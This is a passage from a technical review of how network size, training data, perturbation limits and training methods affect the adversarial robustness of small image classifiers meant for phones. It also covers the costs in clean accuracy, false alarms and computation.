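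Other theorists have questioned how general the factor d is. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs and obtains a bound of only √(n/p), so on the order of n parameters may be enough for some data. Under another bound for arbitrary data, which More, Das and colleagues (2026) build on in *Does Order Matter*, L grows at least like n^(1/d). For MNIST, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so the bound rules out almost nothing. More, Das and colleagues also showed that a smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely must have a higher loss under attack on new data than on its training data. This gives developers a reason to avoid fitting the noise at all, whatever the network's size.

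*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) supports the lesson of the three points. It shows that robust interpolation needs no more parameters than ordinary interpolation when the ratio of the attack radius to the distance separating the classes is small, and that the requirement grows as this ratio rises. The ratio may be small for the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. For MNIST at ε = 0.3 it is at least 0.3, because two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can't be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm.

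### Robustness on new inputs

Interpolation concerns only the training examples, but a phone's classifier has to withstand attacks on inputs it has never seen. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin et al., 2022) proves that withstanding such attacks can require exponentially many weights, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes.

Their construction extends the three-point example. It divides each of d − 1 coordinates into K positions and puts a point at every crossing of the grid, for K^(d−1) points in total. It gives each point an arbitrary label and shifts the point very slightly up or down along the last coordinate according to that label. A flat boundary between the points shifted up and those shifted down classifies every point correctly. But an attacker can undo the shift, so a robust classifier has to determine the label from the grid position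 alone, where there may be no pattern to learn. With ten positions and eleven coordinates, it would have to store ten billion arbitrary labels.

The table gives their bounds on the number of weights, leaving out constants and logarithms, for N training examples and d input values.

| What the network must do | Enough in every case | Needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolate the training set robustly | Nd | √(Nd) |
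| Withstand attacks on new inputs | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| The same, when a flat boundary separates the classes | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| The same, when data and attacks stay on a k-dimensional surface | exponential in k | exponential in k |

The √(Nd) in the first row is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result because a very deep network can have a VC dimension close to the square of its number of weights.

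The exponential bounds show that some tasks are out of reach for any practical network, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. Neighbouring photographs tend to share a label, while neighbouring points on the grid need not. Malware classification may be closer to the tasks that are out of reach, because two apps that differ in a few features can correctly get different labels, but nobody has shown that it is one of them either. The last row of the table looks encouraging for digits, for which one study found about ten intrinsic dimensions, but it applies only if the attacker also stays on the surface where real digits lie. An attacker who alters pixels freely does not stay on that surface.

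Li, Jin and colleagues conjecture that poor robust accuracy is mainly due to the limits on what networks of practical size can represent. They were responding to Yang and colleagues (2020), who blamed training algorithms for failing to find a robust classifier. Yang and colleagues had observed that the classes in real image datasets lie much further apart than the usual attack radius, so such a classifier exists. Both can be right, because a robust classifier can exist but be too complex for a network of a given size to represent. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) adds the theoretical result that accuracy under attack on new data may be limited to a low level where robust interpolation is much harder than ordinary interpolation.

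### What a small network can represent and what training finds

When PGD training turns a small network into a constant classifier, either no setting of its weights is both accurate and robust, or such a setting exists and training fails to find it. Mądry and colleagues favoured the first explanation. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence for the second.

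Liu and colleagues started with linear classifiers, whose weights adversarial training shrinks. Once the perturbation limit ε is large enough, setting every weight to zero gives the lowest worst-case loss, and the classifier becomes constant. Deep networks don't have to become constant, but they start out nearly so because their initial weights are small random numbers. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that a larger ε made the early gradients smaller, so the network took longer to move away from its starting point.

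ReLU units make this worse for narrow networks. A unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Adversarial training tends to favour dead units because an attacker can't change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient and the layers after it no longer depend on the image. The network then gives the same answer for every image, and further training can't fix this. A layer of four filters is much more likely to die completely than a layer of 64.

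Liu and colleagues proposed raising ε gradually from zero to its target, so that the network first learns to tell the digits apart and then to withstand larger changes. They tried this at ε = 0.4 on networks with the same layout as Mądry and colleagues' networks. At two and four times the width of the smallest network, training with a constant ε failed to converge, while training with a rising ε gave competitive results. The narrower of the two had about 50,000 weights, a quarter of the number at which robust accuracy had jumped in the earlier experiment, and was trained at a larger ε. Much of that jump therefore probably occurred because training had failed on the smaller networks, rather than because they were too small to represent a robust classifier.

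The same change helped large networks much less. At sixteen times the smallest width, it lowered the error under the strongest attack tested from 19.6% to 16.8%, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it lowered the error under a strong version of PGD by only one or two percentage points. A developer who trains a small network with a constant ε may therefore conclude that the network is too small when it only needed a smaller ε at the start of training.

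Liu and colleagues note that developers have obtained small, robust networks by pruning large ones, which means removing weights after training. Small networks can therefore have good weight settings that training them directly often misses. The large digit network of Mądry and colleagues is consistent with this, since it left most of its first-layer filters unused. A pruned network may still be wide, with few weights in each layer, so its success doesn't prove that a narrow network with the same number of weights could be as robust.

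*GRAPE* (2026) instead adds capacity to a small network during adversarial training. It cites an earlier study of network shapes, which found that more parameters don't necessarily make a network more robust, and that shrinking its last stage can sometimes improve robustness.

Theory also suggests that extra width helps training itself. Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a wide enough network reaches a loss close to the best available near its starting point. The width their proof requires grows with the sixteenth power of the depth and the inverse seventh power of the tolerated gap in loss. For four layers and a gap of 0.1, those two factors alone come to about 4 × 10¹⁶ units. Width alone isn't sufficient, though. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), which studies regression with infinitely wide networks, shows that early stopping gives the best achievable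 rate of error under attack, while the simplest function that fits every training point exactly has an error under attack that grows without limit.

### Too few weights or too few examples

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, argue instead that adversarial examples exist because limited training data leaves the decision boundary in the wrong place. They trained networks in the ordinary way on increasing amounts of data, adding artificial images once the real ones ran out. As the data grew, robustness first fell and then rose, until hardly any attacks succeeded.

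They then varied the number of filters, again with ordinary training. Wider networks resisted FGSM and PGD better, but not the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss to search for a small successful change. Sun, Zhu and Lin concluded that capacity brings no real robustness. Their result casts doubt on Mądry and colleagues' observation that larger networks resist one-step attacks better even without adversarial training. It does not apply to adversarially trained networks, for which the evidence on size is much stronger.

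Sun, Zhu and Lin's results on data size need the same caution. As the data grew, the networks became so confident that their gradients almost vanished. The researchers regard this as a sign of real robustness, but it may be gradient masking.

A shortage of data can't explain why small networks collapse, because larger networks learned from the same 60,000 digits. Limited data better explains robust overfitting in large networks, which can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. Gao and colleagues likewise observe that extra capacity improves the training loss much more than it improves robustness on new data. More data can even make a small network's task harder, since the number of weights needed for robust interpolation grows with the number of examples.

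A developer can tell underfitting from overfitting by attacking the training images as well as the test images. If the network does badly on both, it is too small or badly trained, and raising ε gradually during training is easy to try before enlarging the network. If it does well on the training images but badly on the test images, more data or earlier stopping is more likely to help than a larger network.

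## How large is the measured gap between small and large models?

On CIFAR-10, a robustly trained network with about 11 million parameters scores seven or eight points lower in robust accuracy than one with 267 million trained the same way. MobileNetV2, which has roughly 2.3 million parameters in its usual CIFAR-10 version, scores about three points lower still. These gaps are much smaller than the gain from adversarial training, because undefended networks of any size score about 0% against the same attack.

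### Networks trained with the same recipe

Isolating the effect of size requires keeping the training method and data the same. RobustBench lists several papers that trained networks of different sizes, including two from 2021. Gowal and colleagues added 100 million artificial images to the training data, and Rebuffi and colleagues added 1 million. The table shows their robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, along with Rebuffi and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes and its own RobustBench board. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is how many times wider it is than a basic ResNet.

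| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Rebuffi and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Rebuffi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 66.10% | 64.20% | 34.64% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 60.73% | 32.06% |
| PreActResNet-18 | about 11 million | 58.50% | 56.66% | 28.50% |

Each halving of the parameter count lowers the score more as the networks get smaller. With Gowal and colleagues' recipe, the score drops 2.7 points between 267 million and 36 million parameters, which is almost three halvings, or about one point per halving. It drops another 4.9 points between 36 million and 11 million, which is fewer than two halvings, or nearly three points per halving. Rebuffi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern, with drops of about 1.2 points per halving at first and 2.4 later. Some of the second drop may come from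 the switch in design from WideResNet to PreActResNet.

Other training recipes give similar gaps. In seven pairs of CIFAR-10 entries, each pair from a single paper, the WideResNet-28-10 or 34-10 scored 3.9 to 7.0 points higher than the 18-layer ResNet. Extra size adds very little among the largest networks. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a 106-layer WideResNet, which scored only 0.4 points higher than the 70-layer one.

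An attacker can cause errors on 33% of the images that Gowal and colleagues' smallest network classifies correctly, compared with 26% for their largest. On unaltered images, the smallest network is only 1.4 points less accurate, so a developer who tests only on those would think it almost as good.

The gap is smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, but larger in proportion. With the same training recipe, the smallest network's robust accuracy is 18% lower than the largest network's on CIFAR-100, compared with 12% lower on CIFAR-10. Small networks may therefore fall further behind on tasks with many classes, though two datasets are not much evidence.

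### MobileNetV2 against ResNet-18

An 11-million-parameter network is still large for a phone. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 and attacked them with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Squeeze training, the last method in the table, trains on low-loss inputs from the perturbation set as well as the usual high-loss ones.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
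|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD | 48.04% | 45.11% | 24.68% | 23.25% |
| TRADES | 47.63% | 46.51% | 22.69% | 23.18% |
| Squeeze training | 50.01% | 47.12% | 26.04% | 24.64% |

MobileNetV2 has about a fifth of ResNet-18's parameters but scores only one to three points lower on CIFAR-10, and it scores slightly higher on CIFAR-100 when both are trained with TRADES. Differences of about a point mean little here, because each score has a sampling error of about half a point with 10,000 test images, and results can also vary between training runs.

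Li and colleagues also used squeeze training on a WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million parameters. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.33%, 7.2 points higher than MobileNetV2's. MobileNetV2 therefore reached 87% of the larger network's robust accuracy with a twentieth of the parameters. The same study found that small networks do even better when they learn from a large robust one.

The small loss from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 doesn't fit the steepening in the RobustBench results. MobileNetV2's design may use its parameters more efficiently, or ResNet-18 may have had more to gain from the extra images in the RobustBench recipes. Li and colleagues' experiments can't separate these explanations because they include only one phone-sized design, at one size. They also don't cover the networks of tens of thousands of weights that run on microcontrollers.

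### Size compared with data and training time

A small model with better training can outscore a much larger one. Gowal and colleagues' PreActResNet-18, trained with 100 million generated images, scored 58.50%. An earlier WideResNet-70-16 on RobustBench, trained without extra images, scored 57.14% with about 24 times as many parameters. The PreActResNet-18 also scored more than 14 points higher than the original wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues.

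The best score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, as of April 2026, is 73.71%, from a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% with a 302-million-parameter vision transformer, a model that cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine.

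Their experiments also show how much training time matters. After 2,000 passes through a CIFAR-sized set of images, the 302-million-parameter transformer scored 72.17% and one with 85 million parameters scored 71.31%. After 6,000 passes, the smaller one scored 72.52%, more than the larger one had after 2,000. At the speeds Wu and colleagues report, those 6,000 passes took slightly less time than the larger network's 2,000, so a network less than a third of the size did as well with about the same training time.

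The amount of training data mattered even more. The 85-million-parameter transformer was 56.85% accurate under a 40-step PGD attack when trained on only the original CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% accurate when trained with nine generated images for every original one. Transformers depend more on large amounts of data than convolutional networks do, so a MobileNet might gain less from the extra images.

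### A scaling law for robust training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted a formula to the trade between size and data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and modelled the loss on test images as:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean images with sensitivity to attack. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term is the loss due to limited network size, and it shrinks as the network grows. The second is the loss due to limited data, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited.

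B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The fitted E was 0.56 for one of the better image generators, and the formula gave 0.48 for perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues left two generators out when fitting the constants, and the fit also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from those two.

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula gives the best model size for any compute budget. In the fit, the best N grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the best D as compute to the power 0.52, so the two should grow at nearly the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large by this standard. A 79-million-parameter network trained with the same compute scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder.

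Even with perfect images and unlimited compute, the formula predicts robust accuracy of only about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues traced this limit to the test itself. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network and also gave them to GPT-4. They judged 727 invalid because the alteration had hidden the object or turned it into something else. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

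The true gap between small and large networks may be wider than the measured one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones. If the same holds between more and less robust networks, images that are invalid because they also fool people lower the large network's score more than the small one's.

### How far a developer can shrink the network

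For an on-device model, it matters how much extra training can make up for a smaller network. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute. Each training step takes half the compute, so the smaller network trains on about 2.2 times as many images.

Further halvings require much more compute. The table extends their formula with α and β both set to 0.17, which reproduces the 10% figure. The powers 0.48 and 0.52 imply that the fitted exponents are nearly equal.

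| Size relative to the best size | Training images | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 1/4 | 6.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1/8 | 26 times | 3.2 times |
| 1/16 | about 230 times | about 14 times |

At about one fifty-ninth of the best size, no amount of data lets a network match the best-sized network's loss, because A/N^α alone equals all of that network's loss above E. The exact fraction depends heavily on α, but any positive α gives such a limit. More data can only bring a small network closer to its own lowest possible loss, which is E + A/N^α.

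If the best size is 79 million parameters, a sixteenth is about 5 million, which is below the smallest network in the fit. Most phone models are smaller still, and a microcontroller network may be a hundred times smaller. The formula is a poor guide at these sizes because its smooth curve cannot represent the collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw when they trained very small networks on digits. The larger multiples of data in the table would also require far more than the 100 million images used in the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues tested only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, so the constants for a MobileNet could be quite different. Halving a large robust network is very likely to work, but shrinking one to phone size in the same way is untested.

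### ImageNet

ImageNet has larger images and 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on it at ε = 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compares three sizes each of a vision transformer (ViT) and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, all trained for 50 passes through the data. It also lists results from an earlier paper for XCiT, which combines ideas from both designs.

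| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 47.5% (29 million) | 52.4% (50 million) | 54.4% (89 million) |
| ViT | 44.0% (23 million) | 48.8% (40 million) | 52.6% (87 million) |
| XCiT | 41.8% (26 million) | 45.2% (46 million) | 47.6% (104 million) |

In all three families, each doubling in size brings a larger gain between small and medium than between medium and large. For ConvNeXt, the gain per doubling falls from about six points to about two and a half. CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern, but even the smallest network in these three families has more than 20 million parameters, several times as many as a MobileNet.

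Training longer, for 250 to 300 passes, shrinks the gap between the small and large ViT from 8.6 to 6.6 points but barely changes the gap for ConvNeXt.

Design and training again matter more than size. Among the networks with 25 to 29 million parameters that Singh and colleagues list, robust accuracy ranges from 33.2% for an older ResNet-50 to 50.2% for their best small ConvNeXt. That ConvNeXt also beats a 104-million-parameter network from another paper, which scored 48.9%. They also replaced the small ViT's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. This added 0.7 million parameters and raised robust accuracy from 44.0% to 48.1% after 300 passes, almost as much as going from small to medium did.

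A smaller network can be more robust than a larger one of a different design. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested four networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet at four perturbation limits. At the largest limit, DenseNet-161, with 25 million parameters, had a robust accuracy of 54.2%, while VGG-16, with 138 million, had 45.8%. Within the ResNet family, a wider network beat the standard ResNet-50 at three of the four limits but was one point behind at the largest. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to which of two unrelated designs will be more robust.

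### Lightweight designs that don't improve with size

Some evidence suggests that enlarging networks designed for phones doesn't reliably make them more robust. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tested 49 standard designs on ImageNet after training each family under matched conditions. Larger networks were more robust in most families, but not reliably in MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, all designed for phones. Tang and colleagues also drew hundreds of smaller networks from three large trained ones, and robustness rose with size in the two ResNet groups but not in the MobileNetV3 group. They also report that extra training data didn't help some lightweight designs.

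These networks had no adversarial training, so the comparison is of limited use to a developer who plans to use that method. Conventionally trained networks keep some accuracy only against tiny perturbations. One vision transformer in the study was 22% accurate under the worst of several attacks at their smallest limits (ε = 0.5/255 for ℓ∞ attacks) and less than 0.1% accurate at the middle limits (ε = 2/255 for ℓ∞). Differences between networks this fragile may be a poor guide to how the same designs would respond to adversarial training.

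The choice of optimiser may also explain part of the result. Tang and colleagues trained all the convolutional networks in the size comparison with SGD. When they switched the largest MobileNetV3 to AdamW, its accuracy under PGD rose from 11.4% to 21.6% and its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%. The larger lightweight networks may therefore have been badly trained. The researchers recommend AdamW for lightweight networks, but its benefit under adversarial training would still need testing.

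EfficientNets, another family of efficient designs, became less robust to ℓ∞ attacks as they grew. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because larger EfficientNets take larger images, from 224 pixels a side for the smallest to 260 for the third-smallest. An attacker who can change every pixel by ε gains power with every added pixel. Under ℓ2 attacks, where the total change stays fixed, larger EfficientNets were more robust. But higher resolution helped Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, which trained on images 224 pixels a side and were most robust when tested at 256 or 288.

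Older evidence from segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, suggests that larger models are not always more robust. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) compared E-Net, ICNet and Dilated-Net, whose weights take up 1.5 MB, 30.1 MB and 512.6 MB. Attacks reduced the quality of all three by similar proportions. Dilated-Net was more robust only against one-step attacks that changed pixels by at least 4 brightness levels out of 255. Adding a module to Dilated-Net made it more accurate on clean images but slightly less robust.

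These networks had no adversarial training either. The small ones also relied heavily on residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, and networks built on ResNets were generally more robust in the same study. Arnab and colleagues caution against comparing capacity across different designs. Their result is good evidence that a small network need not be unusually fragile under ordinary training, but it can't show how much robustness adversarial training could add.

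Size seems to help more against attackers who don't use gradients. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on visible changes such as coloured geometric masks, image corruption and artistic renderings. A tenfold increase in model size went with a 13.4-point lower attack success rate, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training data. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so size may not account for the whole difference. An attacker with the weights can search for the worst change to each image, which none of these tests did.

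## What does robust training cost in accuracy, false alarms and computation?

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered inputs. When Li and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, its clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 79.99%. The table shows the clean accuracy of both small networks in their study.

| Training | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
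|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28% | 91.82% | 77.72% | 71.92% |
| PGD | 82.50% | 79.99% | 57.52% | 56.00% |
| TRADES | 82.78% | 80.98% | 56.32% | 56.82% |
| Squeeze training | 83.43% | 80.05% | 55.75% | 54.53% |

PGD training reduced accuracy less in MobileNetV2, the smaller network, than in ResNet-18. MobileNetV2's accuracy fell by 11.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 on CIFAR-100, while ResNet-18's fell by 12.8 and 20.2. Much of ResNet-18's advantage under ordinary training may have come from fragile patterns that it could no longer use after robust training.

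### How ε and the TRADES weight change the loss

Clean accuracy falls as the perturbation limit, ε, increases. *SORA* compares fast training methods on CIFAR-10 at four values of ε. The table shows two of them: N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise before its single attack step, and ATAS, which adapts the size of its attack step.

| ε in training | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, under PGD | ATAS, clean | ATAS, under PGD |
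|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% | 90.63% | 61.53% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% | 87.25% | 41.91% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% | 86.89% | 12.08% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% | 83.89% | 8.86% |

With N-FGSM, clean accuracy fell by eight to ten points each time the limit ε rose by four brightness levels. ATAS lost much less clean accuracy, but at the two larger limits its training had mostly failed to make the network robust. A network that barely loses clean accuracy as ε grows may therefore not be robust.

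The perturbation limit used in training should reflect how much attackers can actually change the input. A larger limit lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs without adding protection against those attackers.

The TRADES weight also affects how much clean accuracy a network loses. On ResNet-18, raising the weight from 1 to 5 gained about as much robust accuracy as it lost in clean accuracy, but the last step, from 4 to 5, lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.4. On WideResNet-34-10, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raised robust accuracy by 7.5. This suggests that larger networks lose less clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy they gain, though the comparison covers only two networks.

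### Why accuracy and robustness might conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each equal to ηy plus zero-mean noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

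Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the right label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts that mean to −0.03, and the sign is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack hardly changes the strong feature, because 0.06 is small compared with 1.

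A cleverer classifier can't escape the problem. After the attack, a typical input of class +1 has a strong feature near +1 and weak features that average about −0.03. An unaltered input of class −1 looks essentially the same when its strong feature happens to be misleading. A classifier that gets the unaltered input right must get the attacked one wrong. Misleading strong features occur in 5% of inputs and correct ones in 95%, which leads to the bound:

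robust accuracy ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) × clean error = 19 × clean error

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data doesn't change these limits, because the conflict is in the task.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data is scarce, most clearly on MNIST digits. The altered images then act as extra examples. The benefit faded and then reversed as the training set grew.

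Real images also contain features that are useful but fragile. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models trained only on such features performed well above chance. Robust models lost some accuracy, slightly more at ε = 8/255 than at 4/255. A medical app on a phone may therefore have to give up diagnostic information to become robust.

### How much of the loss is avoidable

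*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that this conflict applies to ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between image classes and found them so large that they concluded the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They accepted that very similar images of different classes may exist, but argued that such images are too rare to appear in the test sets.

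*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy is lost because the family of classifiers is too simple, like the straight line in the earlier example of three points. If Nakkiran is right, a richer family of classifiers could in principle avoid the loss, but a developer who can't enlarge the network may have to accept it.

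Results from large networks support the view that much of the loss is avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on generated images. It had 93.11% clean accuracy and robust accuracy above 70%. Their largest network reached 93.68% clean accuracy. The best ordinary networks are close to 100% on CIFAR-10, so at this level of robustness an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness can account for a loss of only about six points there, and MobileNetV2 lost nearly twice that.

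Changing the training objective has helped much less. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that a change of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Using weaker attacks on these images during training improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Together with a second change to the objective, this raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, but most of the accuracy loss remained.

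Wang and colleagues also list twelve methods tested on another 18-layer network, PreActResNet-18. The method with the highest clean accuracy, 85.50%, had the lowest robust accuracy, 37.20%.

There is less evidence for phone-sized networks. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, TRADES gave MobileNetV2 about one point more clean accuracy and 1.4 points more robust accuracy than PGD training, so a better training objective can help a small network too. More data probably also helps. When trained with generated images, Gowal and colleagues' smallest network was nearly as accurate on clean inputs as their largest, but it is unknown whether MobileNetV2 would gain as much.

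*Integrated Robust Optimization for Lightweight Transformer Models in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2025) reports almost no trade-off in a small model, but its robust accuracy looks doubtful. The study used TRADES to train MobileViT, a phone-sized mix of convolutional network and transformer. A version with about 5.5 million parameters reached 92.38% clean and 81.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That robust accuracy is well above the best AutoAttack scores of networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the study tested only with attacks weaker than AutoAttack. After the study's more conventional adversarial training, the same model scored a much more believable 47.59% under PGD.

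### Uneven losses across classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. An average loss of 12 points over ten equally common classes could mean a loss of six points in eight of them and 36 in the other two. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes research that found uneven accuracy and robustness between classes, specifically in adversarially trained models. The survey reports that giving weak classes more weight during training to correct this reduced overall performance.

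Accuracy probably falls most for similar classes, because a robust boundary between them has to stay far from examples of both. An app that identifies plant diseases could still recognise healthy leaves well but confuse two diseases that need different treatments. Developers should therefore compare each class's accuracy before and after robust training.

### From lost accuracy to false alarms

Nearly every input to a security filter is legitimate, so performance on legitimate inputs matters most for everyday use. Robust training can increase false alarms because the filter must also catch altered versions of malicious items that an attacker could produce, and some legitimate items may resemble them.

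Suppose a filter checks a million items, of which 100 are malicious, and catches 90 of those. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items it wrongly flags.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.5% | about 5,000 | 2% |

Raising a message filter's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.4 points but produces five times as many false alarms. Someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would lose one every ten days instead of one every 50. If the rate rose by 12 points, similar to MobileNetV2's loss of accuracy on photographs, the filter would produce about 120,000 more false alarms per million legitimate messages. The loss of accuracy on a security task may be much smaller, as it is on handwritten digits.

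A filter usually gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold. After robust training, the developer can raise the threshold until the false-positive rate is back at 0.1%, but the filter then misses more malicious items. A fair comparison sets the standard and robust filters to the same false-positive rate and counts the malicious items each one catches, with and without an attack.

Measuring such low rates takes a large test set. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 legitimate items produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. With 10,000 items there would be only about ten false alarms, and the estimate could easily be off by a third.

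### Training time

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step training iteration with TRADES costs nine times as much as an ordinary one. They count in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once from input to output:

- An ordinary iteration costs about three: one forward pass, and a backward pass that costs about two.
- Each attack step costs about two, because it needs the gradient only for the image and not for the weights. Ten steps cost 20.
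- The attack also needs the network's output on the clean image, which costs one.
- The TRADES update costs six, because it processes both the clean and the altered image.

The total is 27, compared with three for ordinary training. By the same count, the total for plain PGD training is 23, nearly eight times the ordinary figure. The earlier factor of 11, also given in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is higher because every attack step is counted as a full training step.

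Measured times can be lower. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) trained ResNet-18 for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. FGSM-PGI, in the last row, is a one-step method that starts each attack from the alteration it found in the previous pass.

| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
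| Ordinary | 0.57 | 94.64% | 0.00% |
| PGD, ten steps | 2.34 | 81.53% | 48.33% |
| TRADES, ten steps | 3.50 | 82.11% | 50.16% |
| N-FGSM, one step | 0.58 | 81.21% | 45.17% |
| FGSM-PGI, one step | 0.89 | 81.48% | 48.41% |

PGD training took about four times as long as ordinary training, and TRADES about six times. N-FGSM took hardly any longer than ordinary training even though it computes an extra gradient, so the ordinary run probably didn't use the GPU fully. FGSM-PGI matched PGD's robust accuracy in well under half the time.

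Preparing the data can also take much of the training time. In the MobileViT study, one pass of ten-step PGD training took 90 minutes, largely because the processor was enlarging every image from 32 to 256 pixels a side. Moving that work to the graphics card halved the time.

Training on generated data multiplies the computation required. You and Lee's 100 passes amount to about 5 million images. At the same speed, PGD training on 100 million images would take about 47 hours, which is still practical for one small classifier. Training Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than 10²¹ operations.

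Extra computation soon adds little robust accuracy. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 networks for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. In their fit, ten times the computation raised the best robust accuracy by only about one percentage point (a relative gain of about 2%), while carbon emissions grew about ninefold.

### Cost on the device

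Robust training does not increase a network's running time or memory use on the phone as long as the design stays the same. Some other defences add computation for every input. *LightPure* (2024), for example, cleans each image before classification, which adds latency and takes about 35 MB of memory on a Jetson, a small computer for embedded AI.

The device must do more computation if the developer chooses a larger network to regain accuracy or robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues give 10.5 billion operations per image for WideResNet-28-10 and 77.6 billion for WideResNet-70-16. In the RobustBench results, that sevenfold increase raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three points.

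Few published studies measure robust models on real devices. The MobileViT study ran its adversarially trained network on a Xiaomi 11 phone, in an app that displayed the time each image took. But its reported phone results cover only the network's answers, not its speed or energy use.

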